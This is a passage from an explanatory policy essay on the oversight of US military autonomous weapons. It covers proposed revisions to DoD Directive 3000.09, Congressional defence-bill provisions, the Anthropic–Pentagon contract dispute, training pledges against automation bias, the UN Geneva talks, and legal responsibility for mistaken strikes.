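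Gallego was objecting to a document that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen, and a quick revision could still be strong. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the update because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. The Army's failure to correct Patriot's known faults before the 2003 war gives some reason to doubt this. Outsiders also have little evidence to judge by, because the Pentagon has said very little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

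### How much faster to field new weapons

Slow approval can also lead to deaths. If a better defence against drones spends an extra year in review, the troops it would have protected must rely on the old one in the meantime, and no investigation will attribute the resulting deaths from missed threats to the review. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months and has to take account of what adversaries are doing.

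The Pentagon is already moving to field counter-drone weapons faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to shorten the long approval process for buying and fielding them. The department also plans a new command for drones and robots, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). One of the command's stated aims is to win the "cost exchange", which means spending less to attack or defend than the enemy spends in response.

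These are good reasons to buy weapons faster, but weak arguments against the directive's senior review. A supervised weapon that protects a crewed base from a drone swarm is already exempt from that review. The Pentagon could get such weapons sooner by speeding up contracts and production or by cutting testing, but less testing would make wrong shots more likely in weapons that may fire without human approval.

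For weapons that do need senior review, such as a drone that seeks targets far from any base, urgency is a weaker argument because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. An enemy might gain an advantage by fielding such weapons first, but the directive already allows a waiver for urgent need. Anyone who wants to abolish the review must explain why that waiver is not enough.

### What Congress has proposed

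The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June that would turn much of the directive into law. According to Liang, it keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must have "ultimate human responsibility". It would also require weapons to have operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop, a fail-safe that allows manual control, enough information to monitor the system, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

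The records could be the most useful of these, as the Aegis tapes were after the Vincennes disaster. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Pooling near misses would give the armed forces more to learn from than rare disasters do.

A right to intervene is less useful on the fastest weapons, such as a tank's protection system, where the crew can only really control when to switch it on. The draft also leaves part of the problem of definition unsolved because, according to NOTUS, it does not spell out what human judgement would look like when the military plans an attack. Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also find important gaps in how the Senate proposals protect civilians.

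The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version mostly tells the Pentagon to consider the same subjects when it updates the directive, leaving the details to the Pentagon.

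On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two chambers' bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. Neither chamber had passed the negotiated text when the committee released it, and its wording may differ from the Senate committee's June draft. Putting the human-judgement standard into law would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time.

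### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same weakness, that a policy can change, was partly at issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions". The White House set out the government's case in NSPM-11, which says no company should be able to disable or prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, and tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with temporary exceptions. The government has a strong point about dependence, because a supplier should not be able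 to turn off a crew's software during a raid, and voters did not choose the supplier. But a ban on certain uses, agreed before delivery, need not give anyone that ability, and a company may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. "Any lawful use" also protects less than it seems to, because no American law specifically forbids a fully autonomous weapon and the directive is only policy.

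### Training pledges and the UN talks

The broadest commitment on automation bias outside the United States is a political one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the American government launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. These states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can make sound judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it applies to software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

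The declaration is not legally binding, and a state could satisfy its wording with a lecture. Bahner and colleagues found that warning people that an aid can fail does much less than having them practice with its failures. A stronger pledge would commit states to running exercises with hidden failures and measuring how many their operators catch. The declaration also does not specifically address the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, which can let a missile through.

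States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding agreement by 2026. Recent drafts have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term its critics prefer. This compromise makes agreement easier but doesn't settle whether to limit how long a supervised gun can stay in automatic mode.

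The states met again from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider a text that could become the basis of an agreement (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). They work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Even if they agree on a new protocol, it takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. No such protocol governs crews at sea today.

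### Who is responsible for a wrong shot

The Defense Department official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. This does not settle how to divide responsibility between them when the operator had only seconds to decide but the commander had days.

The law of war judges people by the information reasonably available to them at the time. The war crime of attacking civilians also requires intent, so an honest misidentification is normally not a crime. A court or a fair-minded colleague could find little to blame in an operator who had three seconds to veto a shot and no sign that anything was wrong. The same test is much more demanding for the captain who left the gun in automatic mode near an air route, because he or she had 90 days to check the flight schedules and change the mode.

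Whether an operator who follows a recommendation deserves blame depends on what they knew and had time to check. An officer who reads in a timetable that an airliner is due, ignores it and fires has to explain why. In the Tornado case, the people who knew of Patriot's classification fault and did not tell its crews bear most of the responsibility.

The directive gives some support for investigating more than the operator's decision after a wrong shot. Its definition of a system failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a wrong shot can count as a failure of the weapon even if a person approved it. Designers have to make such failures unlikely, and the services have to certify their operators' training. An investigator can therefore ask who approved the design and who certified the training.

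Not all of these people can be held criminally liable. Commanders can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but an operator's honest mistake is not a crime, and software cannot commit one. A state can still owe reparation when its forces break the law, even if no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.

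Companies are harder to hold responsible. Relatives of some of the passengers sued the American government and companies involved in building Aegis, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because the deaths had resulted from combat. The court therefore never decided whether a better display would have saved the aircraft.
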